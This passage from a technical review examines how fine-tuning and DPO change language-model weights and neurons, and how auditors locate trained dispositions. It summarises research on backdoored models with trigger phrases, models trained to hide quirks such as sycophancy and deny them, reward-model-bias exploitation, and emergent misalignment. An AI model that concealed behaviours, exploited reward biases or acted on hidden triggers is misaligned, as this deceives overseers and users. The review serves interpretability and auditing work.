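They then repeated the training from the same starting point but allowed only the previously changed weights to move. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended up the same as in the first run, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. The restricted model also did slightly better on reasoning and knowledge tests, averaging 41.9 against 40.3. The other weights evidently did not need to change, although training a different subset might have worked too.

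Many of the same weights change whatever a model is learning, so their positions reflect the starting model more than the new behaviour. This counts against treating the changed weights as the location of what the model learned. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap was also well above chance when the data, the seed and the algorithm all differed. Of the weights that a DPO run changed, 59.1% had also changed in a model trained with another algorithm, PRIME, compared with the 23.0% expected by chance.

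The number of weights that change depends mainly on the training text. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without). Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little adjustment. If so, a sparse update is a sign that the training data were familiar, regardless of what they taught.

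### What storage precision hides

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most current models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring storable numbers therefore grows with the size of the weight, from about 0.000008 near 0.001 to about 0.0005 near 0.1. If training raises a weight of 0.1 by 0.0001, the stored number stays the same.

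Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that this also makes the counting unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next storable number and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality, on a mostly different set of models. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it changed as many as 64% of them.

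When the same group raised the learning rate, so that small changes became large enough to store, most of the sparsity disappeared. The released model runs on the stored numbers, so changes lost in rounding cannot affect its behaviour. But the sparsity is poor evidence that training acted on only a small set of relevant weights, since it may also have pushed most of the others by amounts too small to store.

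Rounding alone does not explain why different runs change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-weight model, each trained by reinforcement learning on different data. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. These shared weights formed stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices.

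Their explanation has three parts. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses keeps each step small, because it can only make responses the model already writes more or less likely. The structure of the original weight matrix W then steers the step away from W's leading singular directions, where a change would disturb the model most. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes.

They tested the second part by rotating or reordering matrices in two layers of a Qwen model without changing its outputs. After training, the overlap between the weights changed in this model and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. Individual weights are therefore a questionable unit for locating a disposition, because which ones change depends on the coordinates used to represent the network.

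Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, mainly in maths and programming. But Zhu and colleagues found that weight changes also avoided W's leading directions in a Llama model after DPO on instruction-following data, so the pattern is not limited to reasoning.

### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Zhu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning rotates W's leading directions and changes its singular values more than reinforcement learning does, and that it targets the weights that reinforcement learning avoids. Later work suggests the difference is less clear-cut.

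Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 sequences of fine-tuning and expressed each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions. If W = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, the update becomes

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀.

A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens a connection W already had between an input direction and an output direction, while an off-diagonal entry connects an existing input direction to a different output direction. If W is not square, part of ΔW can also lie outside these directions.

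Fine-tuning hardly changed W's singular values. The cosine similarity between the lists before and after was above 0.9999 in every case, although this measure doesn't detect uniform rescaling. Qi and colleagues then deleted the diagonal part of the update and tested the models on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where fine-tuning had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the score with the full update. In most cases the diagonal part made up no more than about 1% of the update's squared size, so a small effect is unsurprising. One model with a larger diagonal part is more informative. Deleting that part lowered its score by 4.3 points, while deleting a random change of equal size lowered it by 15.2.

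The exception was a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without the diagonal part, it lost 20.3 points and often failed to reach an answer, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per response instead of 46. This looks more like a change in a disposition, the tendency to reconsider, than a loss of mathematical skill. A part of an update that hardly matters for one behaviour may therefore control another.

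When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, its update was 0.4% to 17% as large as the supervised one. Qi and colleagues found no other geometric property that clearly distinguished the two methods. In one controlled comparison from the same starting model, the two methods produced updates nearly identical in direction and size. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

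Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, found another possible cause by changing supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning one step at a time. They trained rank-16 LoRA updates on maths problems and measured how evenly the squared singular values were spread over the 16 available directions. Reinforcement learning concentrated them in fewer directions at every learning rate tested, whereas supervised fine-tuning spread them out at moderate rates. Replacing human-approved solutions with the model's own correct ones did not remove the difference, but subtracting the average reward did.

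This step compares several responses to the same problem. If two of four responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 while incorrect ones earn 0, subtracting the average gives the correct ones +0.5 and the others −0.5. What the responses have in common largely cancels out, so training acts mostly on their differences. DPO also contrasts responses to a single prompt, so it might concentrate updates in a similar way, but the experiment did not include it.

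Papers also differ somewhat on whether the useful part of an update avoids the original matrix's leading directions. *GCPO* (2026) reports that brief spikes in overlap with those directions often came before a fall in accuracy, and that deliberately increasing the overlap made accuracy fall further. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) proposes that the part of an update that improves reasoning lies inside the original matrix's leading subspace, and its method discards the rest. Both could be right if most of the update's size lies outside the subspace but a small part inside it produces much of the improvement. Measuring the size of each part cannot show how much it contributes.

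### Full rank with one strong direction

The conflict is sharper for ΔW's own singular directions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the top singular direction of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. This recovered on average 99% of the reasoning performance that reinforcement learning had produced. They found no such effect for supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in the models they studied had nearly full rank.

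Some of this conflict arises because a little noise is enough to give a matrix full rank, and rounding can make a low-rank change both sparse and full rank. Suppose training computes a change of [4, 2; 2, 1], which has rank one because the second row is half the first. If the fourth weight is large, rounding may erase its change of 1 when the weight is stored. The stored change is then the example matrix [4, 2; 2, 0], which has full rank but acts almost entirely along one direction.

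But real updates from reinforcement learning are often much less concentrated than the example. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the first singular value stands out, but the rest decline slowly and together hold almost all of the squared size. Without rescaling, the top direction would therefore be too weak to have much effect. If it holds 4% of the squared size, its size is a fifth of the whole update's, so the experimenter multiplies it by five before testing it.

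The experiment therefore shows that an amplified top direction in each matrix is enough for most of the reasoning gain, though the original model may not have relied mainly on that direction. Cai and colleagues also found that several other strong directions substantially improved reasoning when added alone, so there seems to be more than one way to get the same gain.

Other measurements show how much the concentration varies. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model trained by reinforcement learning with LoRA and found that 89% of the squared change in the most-changed matrix was in one direction. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) compared strong and weak directions in a small reasoning model. Keeping the strongest 10% raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, while keeping the weakest 50% raised it to only about 30%.

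One direction may dominate because of the way training contrasts responses, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. This seems a more promising explanation than the one Ye and colleagues offer, which is that the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix. Single-token gradients are also rank-one in supervised fine-tuning, where Cai and colleagues did not find the effect, and an average of many different rank-one matrices can have any rank.

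The evidence on behaviour other than reasoning is weaker and less favourable to the top direction. Ye and colleagues tested five truncated models on following instructions and on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. On each test, four of the five did worse than the full models. Truncating Qwen2.5-7B-R1 lowered its score from 78.2 to 74.6 on instructions and from 77.4 to 73.2 on safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions maintain these abilities.

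Another possibility is that the safety disposition was mostly present before training and ΔW did not damage it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model from which this one was trained, scored 78.7 and 78.3. Reinforcement learning had therefore not improved either score, and truncation lowered both below their starting values. The weaker directions may have been offsetting side effects of the top one, or the amplification may have made those side effects worse. In either case, the disposition would not be located in the weaker directions of ΔW.

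### Top directions in models trained to misbehave

A better test starts with a model known to have acquired a new disposition. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. In each layer, they took the attention and MLP output matrices, which write to the residual stream, and computed the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's ΔW. They recorded how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction during ordinary chats. Their method then flagged any later token whose alignment with at least one direction fell outside the recorded range.

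In eight of nine set-ups, which included LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats. The method worked without knowledge of the triggers or the training data, so the directions of ΔW carry information about the new behaviour.

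The relevant directions were not always the strongest, however. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, a single direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so keeping only the top direction would have discarded it. A behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase may contribute little to the overall size of an update that also changed thousands of ordinary responses.

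Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the public chat models OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that lined up most strongly with each direction, and had another language model describe what they had in common. For Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, against one for OLMo and two for Llama. The method had found a real habit in Qwen, which used emoji in 50% of its responses to 50 prompts where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the number of directions does not measure a habit's strength, since OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama with fewer directions. The method can also miss topics in the fine-tuning data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's data and matched no direction, although the training may not have changed the model's behaviour on politics.

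The main test of truncation for dispositions used 56 models built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, and was further trained not to admit it. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reduced every matrix's update to its top direction and gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting it to confess to unusual traits. GPT-5 then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was correct.

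The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents these results as evidence that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes geometrically.

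The updates were concentrated. Most had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the top direction held at least half of the squared size. However, the test measured whether models admitted their quirks, and a model trained on documents about its quirk has learned a description of it, which is closer to a fact than to a disposition. Even before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. Truncation may therefore have restored the model's tendency to repeat the description without showing where the behaviour itself is located. The post's hypothesis that the top direction holds the quirk and weaker ones hold the training against confession remains unverified, and the test covered only LoRA updates.

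The same post reports a brief trial on a different sycophantic model, trained to exploit 52 known biases of the reward models used in preference training. One of these biases favours adding decimal places to whole numbers. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with only the top direction of each update, and three with the top two or three directions. The updates in this model had higher stable ranks, which makes sense if its sycophancy consists of many separate habits, so a disposition with a single name may span several directions.

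### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Someone still has to guess what singular directions mean. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to describe its own ΔW. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many copies of one model, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. It then trains a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes that copy answer a question about what it learned.

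In the main test, each copy brought up a particular topic only when the user's message started with a certain code. For example, one copy brought up basketball whenever the code began with 432. The group made 4,760 such weight differences, all of rank one, trained the adapter on 4,660 and kept 100 for testing. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", without the code. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

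| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Asking with the trained adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines instead | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 depending on the character's position. It could also describe updates of higher rank and, less reliably for Qwen, updates from full fine-tuning. So a rank-one update to each matrix can encode a behaviour that never appears in ordinary conversation, and another small update can make the model describe it.

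The last row of the table shows how specialised the adapters are. An adapter that could summarise news stories a model had learned was nearly useless for finding hidden topics, and vice versa. Another adapter, trained to report the trigger code, got none of the 100 test cases right. Someone who did not know what kind of change to expect would not know which adapter to use.

Despite its name, the method may not interpret weights directly. The adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model, so it can respond to the activations that ΔW produces, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it uses these or the weights themselves. It might bring out the hidden topic and then turn it into an answer. That would be enough to reveal a disposition, but would not show which layer or matrix contains it.

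### Which changes matter

The effect of a weight change on behaviour depends on both ΔW and the activity x that reaches the matrix. For a given x, the change adds ΔW x to the matrix's output, so a small change can have a large effect if x is large in a direction that ΔW acts on. In the example matrix, activity of strength 1 along the stronger input direction adds 4.8 to the output, but activity of strength 10 along the weaker one adds 8.3. Later layers may amplify either contribution or be unaffected by it.

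Even an exact map of the changed weights does not show which changes matter for the disposition. Adding or subtracting all of ΔW as a task vector doesn't either, because that tests every change at once. The experimenter has to restore or remove parts of the update and measure the disposition each time, as Qi and colleagues did with maths scores. Even this can mislead when the behaviour depends on many changes that are each too small to have a visible effect, as seems true of the tiny adjustments DPO makes to individual neurons.

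## Tracking individual neurons through preference training

Each neuron writes a fixed vector, so an experimenter can work out what the neuron promotes and check whether it fires more or less after training. The most detailed work of this kind is on how DPO reduces toxicity, the tendency to write insults and obscenities. It has produced two conflicting accounts of which neurons matter.

### Finding neurons that write toxic words

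Lee and colleagues worked with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. To find a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity, they first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe averages the last layer's residual stream over the tokens of a comment and takes the inner product of the average with a learned vector w. A higher result means the comment is more likely to be toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held out for testing.

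They then compared w with the output vector vᵢ of every neuron. The vectors closest to w in direction promoted offensive words. Neuron 770 in layer 19 raised the probability of several obscenities, along with "garbage" and "trash". Other neurons promoted insults ("idiots", "stupid") or words of condemnation ("disgrace", "shameful", "coward").

To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, the researchers gave it 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and subtracted one vector from the last layer's residual stream throughout. An automated scorer rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. Subtracting neuron 770's vector lowered the score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting w instead lowered it to 0.245. These vectors can clearly change the model's behaviour, but DPO might still work in some other way.

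### The bypass explanation

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for DPO. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own and the dispreferred one was toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, by which point the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208. The model's predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse.

Preference training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the differences in norm were below 0.00001 on average. The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence, because a vector can change by 14% of its length and still score 0.99. The toxic neurons had changed as little as the rest, so they would still promote the same offensive words whenever they fired.

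The toxic neurons fired less after DPO, however. Their vectors kᵢ had hardly changed, so their input x must have changed. The residual stream entering the MLP of layer 19 had shifted in much the same direction on every prompt, away from the region where neuron 770 fires. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. In their account, DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and trains the model to bypass them.

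The offset is the sum of many small changes in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues compared it with the change in each earlier neuron's output vector and found that the two usually had opposite directions. These changes can still add up to the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the direction of the change when the output vector is multiplied by it. Suppose DPO changes a neuron's output vector by −0.01 along the offset, and the neuron's activation is −0.1. Its contribution along the offset then rises by (−0.01) × (−0.1) = 0.001. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did the same, the layer's contribution would rise by about 4.1.

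If the toxic neurons are intact, making them easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the kᵢ vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's fluency did not change. DPO had evidently left the model able to write toxic text. The experiment does not show whether DPO had reduced toxicity by making those neurons less active, because amplifying them tenfold might make the text toxic whatever DPO had done elsewhere.

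### Patching only the toxic neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested the bypass explanation more directly. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the earlier study, also co-wrote this one. The researchers repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and on three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They used the same prompts but a different toxicity scorer, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

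They trained a new probe for each model and picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with it. They then used activation patching, running the base model with these neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO while the rest of the model ran as usual. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, this patch should produce most of the reduction in toxicity by itself.

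| Model | Base model | DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The patch produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter choice of toxic neurons, limited to those whose output vectors point to recognisably toxic words, did even less. Llama had seven such neurons, and patching them lowered the score only from 0.496 to 0.491. (The last column of the table is for a much larger patch, described below.)

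These percentages don't measure shares of the underlying change. The models always wrote the most probable token, so a toxic word disappears from the text only when another word overtakes it. Suppose a toxic word leads by 2.0 in log-probability and DPO reduces this lead by 2.5, with 0.8 coming from the toxic neurons and 1.7 from everything else. Patching only the toxic neurons leaves a lead of 1.2, and patching only everything else leaves a lead of 0.3, so the model still writes the word in both cases. Each patch therefore appears to have no effect when tested alone, even though applying both removes the word.

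The experiment shows that reducing the toxic neurons' activations is not enough to produce the full shift, but these neurons could account for more than 2.5% to 24% of it. The reverse patch, which would restore their pre-DPO activations in the DPO model, would help clarify their contribution by measuring how much of the toxicity returns.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much toxicity every neuron writes. With ŵ as the probe vector scaled to length 1 and mᵢ as the neuron's average activation, neuron i writes mᵢ(vᵢ · ŵ) along the toxic direction, and DPO reduces this by

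Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before − mᵢvᵢ after) · ŵ.

The output vectors hardly change, so Δᵢ depends almost entirely on the activations. A neuron's output vector may point towards toxicity or away from it, and its activation may be positive or negative. This gives four kinds of neuron that can come to write less toxicity. The numbers below are invented, with one neuron of each kind:

| Output vector | vᵢ · ŵ | Activation before and after | Toxicity written before and after | Change |
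|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | +1 | 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0, 1.8 | −0.20 |
| Toxic, negative activation | +1 | −0.10, −0.15 | −0.10, −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −1 | 1.0, 1.1 | −1.0, −1.1 | −0.10 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −1 | −0.15, −0.10 | 0.15, 0.10 | −0.05 |

Together, the four neurons write 0.40 less toxicity after DPO. The bypass explanation covers only the neuron in the top row, which writes toxic words and fires less after DPO. The other three account for half of the reduction. The output vector of the neuron in the bottom row points away from toxicity, but a negative activation reverses it, so the neuron adds a little toxicity. DPO reduces this effect by bringing the activation closer to zero.

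In Llama, each kind made up about a quarter of the neurons whose toxic output had fallen. In GPT-2, toxic neurons with positive activations made up only 7% of these neurons, while 90% had negative activations.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. Patching can exceed DPO because it leaves out the changes that worked against the reduction. The four groups contain 52% to 58% of each model's neurons, and most of the others shifted toward toxicity during DPO. When Yang and colleagues patched those neurons instead, toxicity rose, so a neuron's projection onto ŵ predicts which way it pushes the model's behaviour.

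The success of the larger patch is less surprising given that in Llama it covers about 239,000 neurons, each chosen because it had moved in the right direction, while the smaller patch covers 256. The change in score as Yang and colleagues added each group in Llama is more informative. Patching the first group, about 61,000 toxic neurons with positive activations, lowered the score only to 0.488, no better than patching 256 neurons. Adding the remaining groups lowered it to 0.465, then 0.391, then 0.278. Either the later groups matter more, or the early patches had narrowed the gap in probability between toxic words and the alternatives without yet making the alternatives more likely.

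Yang and colleagues interpret the nearly even split between neurons as a delicate balance that DPO strikes between opposing effects. The split could also arise mostly by chance. A change unrelated to toxicity would raise the projection of some neurons and lower that of others in about equal numbers, and DPO would need to add only a slight, consistent shift to produce the observed split of 52 to 48.

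They also reduced toxicity without using the DPO model. They took the 55% of neurons in each group most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but the edit did more damage to the text. A measure of overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Each small change adds or removes a little of vᵢ, so their sum in a layer acts much like a steering vector that points away from toxicity.

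In both accounts, preference training makes tiny weight changes that add up across layers, and the base model's toxic neurons survive. The accounts differ on whether the accumulated shift keeps those neurons from firing or pushes the residual stream away from toxic words with little contribution from the neurons. On present evidence, the second effect matters more, at least in the newer models.

Neither account is enough to identify which weights an editor would have to restore, because Δᵢ doesn't show whether a neuron's own weights changed or only its input.

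### How much depends on the probe

All of these results define toxicity with one vector, w, which Lee and colleagues also used to make the training data. They produced the toxic continuations by shifting GPT-2's activations along w during generation, so the two continuations in each training pair differed along w by design. Yang and colleagues trained their models on the same pairs. DPO was therefore likely to shift the models along a similar direction. With preferences collected from people, the shift might align much less closely with a probe.

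Measuring toxicity along a single direction may also be too simple. In a further analysis of GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three directions, each associated with different offensive words, which they extracted from the output vectors of 128 toxic neurons. Most neurons then no longer fitted into any of the four groups. The same neuron could be toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, and DPO could reduce its toxicity along one while increasing it along the other. The four groups therefore depend partly on the choice to measure toxicity along a single direction.

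The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and had not been trained for chat. Toxicity is also unusually easy to trace through neurons, because a reader can often recognise it from a single word and a neuron's output vector promotes particular words. Sycophancy has no such vocabulary, since "yes" is sycophantic only when the user is wrong and the model could have detected the error. The relevant neurons might therefore not promote words of agreement. Sycophancy also depends on attention, and these experiments patched only MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues expect to find the same four groups of neurons for other dispositions that DPO trains as a contrast between two options, but they have not tested this.

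In work on refusing harmful requests, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons that matter most for safety overlap heavily with those that matter most for helpfulness, while the neurons for abilities such as reasoning are distinct. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and activating them as safety training does made the models less helpful. This suggests that two dispositions can use the same neurons but differ in how strongly those neurons fire, so a list of neurons is not enough to identify either disposition.

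### New machinery or old

In the toxicity experiments, DPO worked by adjusting neurons that the model had already formed in pre-training. Jain and colleagues had found a different kind of reuse in 2023, when they fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks. Training added "wrappers", which are localised changes in the later layers that adapt the output of existing computations to the new task. Like the offset in GPT-2, a wrapper leaves the old abilities in place, but someone editing the model would look for it in a few late layers instead of all of them.

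Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes thinly because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it penalises moving away from the base model. This remains a conjecture. The two studies also differed in their models, tasks and data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty barely affected how many weights changed, though they did not measure how the size of the changes was distributed across layers.

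Fine-tuning can also reuse an old signal by giving it a new role. Ward and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), studied backtracking, which is stopping mid-argument to reconsider. They found a direction in the activity of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, that caused backtracking when added to a version of the model fine-tuned for reasoning. Adding the same direction to the base model did not have this effect.

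For emergent misalignment, much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into learned features. OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used two million features learned from GPT-4o before its chat training. Earlier OpenAI work had found that fine-tuning on bad advice made features for misaligned personas more active. The new paper examined the features that became less active, several of which related to answering questions and giving advice.

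The feature whose activity fell the most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Subtracting features of this kind from the original model did little to make it misaligned, but adding the misaligned-persona features did make it misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen one set of existing features and weaken another.

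*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partially replicates the earlier finding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with features learned from the models before fine-tuning. This biases the analysis towards finding that fine-tuning reuses existing features, because it would miss anything that fine-tuning had created from scratch, or would describe it as a mixture of old features. The steering results are less open to this objection, because they show that the old features can change the behaviour.

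Neurons avoid this problem because every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model, and no one has to learn a list of features first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons across base and fine-tuned models. They studied model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

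In each case they looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. They also turned the comparison into auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights, and report that neurons help an auditor discover what a fine-tuned model is hiding. (A second case study in the same post concerns attempts to remove hazardous knowledge, which mostly seemed to hide it.)

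The conclusion is more convincing because it covers such different behaviours. A backdoor responds to a rare trigger, while emergent misalignment affects answers on almost any subject. In subliminal learning, the training text does not describe the trait, so it is hard to see how the model could build a mechanism for it from scratch. It is more plausible that training slightly adjusts functions the model already has.

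Reuse makes a disposition easier to find, because the search can start with neurons whose functions are already known. It also makes removal riskier, because a neuron that fine-tuning has reused for a bad habit may still serve its original function elsewhere, and switching it off would disrupt both. The overlap between safety and helpfulness is one example.

### Spread over many neurons and still readable

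A disposition that involves thousands of neurons could still be easy to understand. Suppose a model becomes more agreeable because 1,000 neurons each raise the log-odds of agreeing by 0.002, for a total of 2. If most of them promote words of assent or respond to a user's opinion, a researcher could group them by function, add up each group's contribution and briefly explain the change. But if the neurons relate to a thousand unrelated subjects, and their other effects cancel out to leave only a shift toward agreement, the total is still 2 but a list of the neurons would not explain the change.

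Facts seem to be readable in individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The post also argues that neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do because researchers have tended to label them by the text that activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels, but its output is simple. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

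Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reach a similar view after studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than any in the toxicity experiments. Most of its neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token increased the model's average prediction error by 2.9%, so only the strongest activations seemed to matter much.

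The number of neurons to read still grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase in error, and counted the neurons each had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold.

A more basic difficulty for dispositions is that preference training may act largely through the weak activations that such tests discard. Idle neurons in GPT-2 have activations just below zero. Yang and colleagues first patched the toxic neurons that had positive activations, which lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.407. Also patching the anti-toxic neurons that had negative activations lowered it to 0.216. The nearly idle neurons thus contributed more than the firing ones, at least when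 patched in that order. Most of the neurons in the four groups had no obvious connection with offensive language, which puts DPO's effect on toxicity closer to the case where the neurons are unreadable.

A small rise in average error does not rule this out. Obscenities are unlikely in most ordinary text, so a model could lose everything DPO had taught it about toxicity and still predict most text about as well as before. Switching off the weak activations in a DPO-trained model and measuring its toxicity would show whether the readable neurons alone can account for the disposition.

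## Swapping internal activity between base and fine-tuned models

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers, neurons and attention heads, so an experimenter can run both on the same prompt and copy activity from either into the other. Yang and colleagues did this for chosen groups of neurons in their toxicity experiments. Copying all the activity at a layer or token position requires no probe or guess about which neurons matter, and it tests much more of the fine-tuning change at once.

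### Sufficiency and reliance

Copying the fine-tuned model's internal activity into the base model tests whether that activity is enough to produce the fine-tuned behaviour. Doing the swap in the other direction tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on the activity that was replaced. Both tests are needed because their results can differ.

Suppose a model shows a habit whenever some internal signal reaches 1, and the base model's signal is 0. Fine-tuning adds 0.6 while the model reads the prompt and another 0.6 while it writes the answer. Copying the fine-tuned model's prompt activity into the base model is then insufficient to produce the habit, since the signal only reaches 0.6, but replacing that activity in the fine-tuned model with the base model's removes the habit. If fine-tuning adds 1.2 at each stage instead, the copied activity is sufficient, but the fine-tuned model keeps the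 habit when its prompt activity is replaced. Someone who tested only sufficiency would wrongly conclude that prompt processing is unimportant in the first case and solely responsible for the habit in the second.

### Replacing the KV cache

Loos and Eberle swapped the KV cache, because in a standard transformer it is the only route by which earlier tokens affect later ones. Their geography models were part of a larger experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Most layers of Qwen3.5 keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens in place of separate keys and values, and the swap included that summary.) They gave each model 12 separate LoRA fine-tunes of three kinds:

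- Four taught conventions: always answering in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Four taught dispositions: sycophancy, and broad misalignment from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports.
- Four taught capabilities: turning shipping records into a house data format, parsing English commands into labelled trees, and writing Georgian or Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

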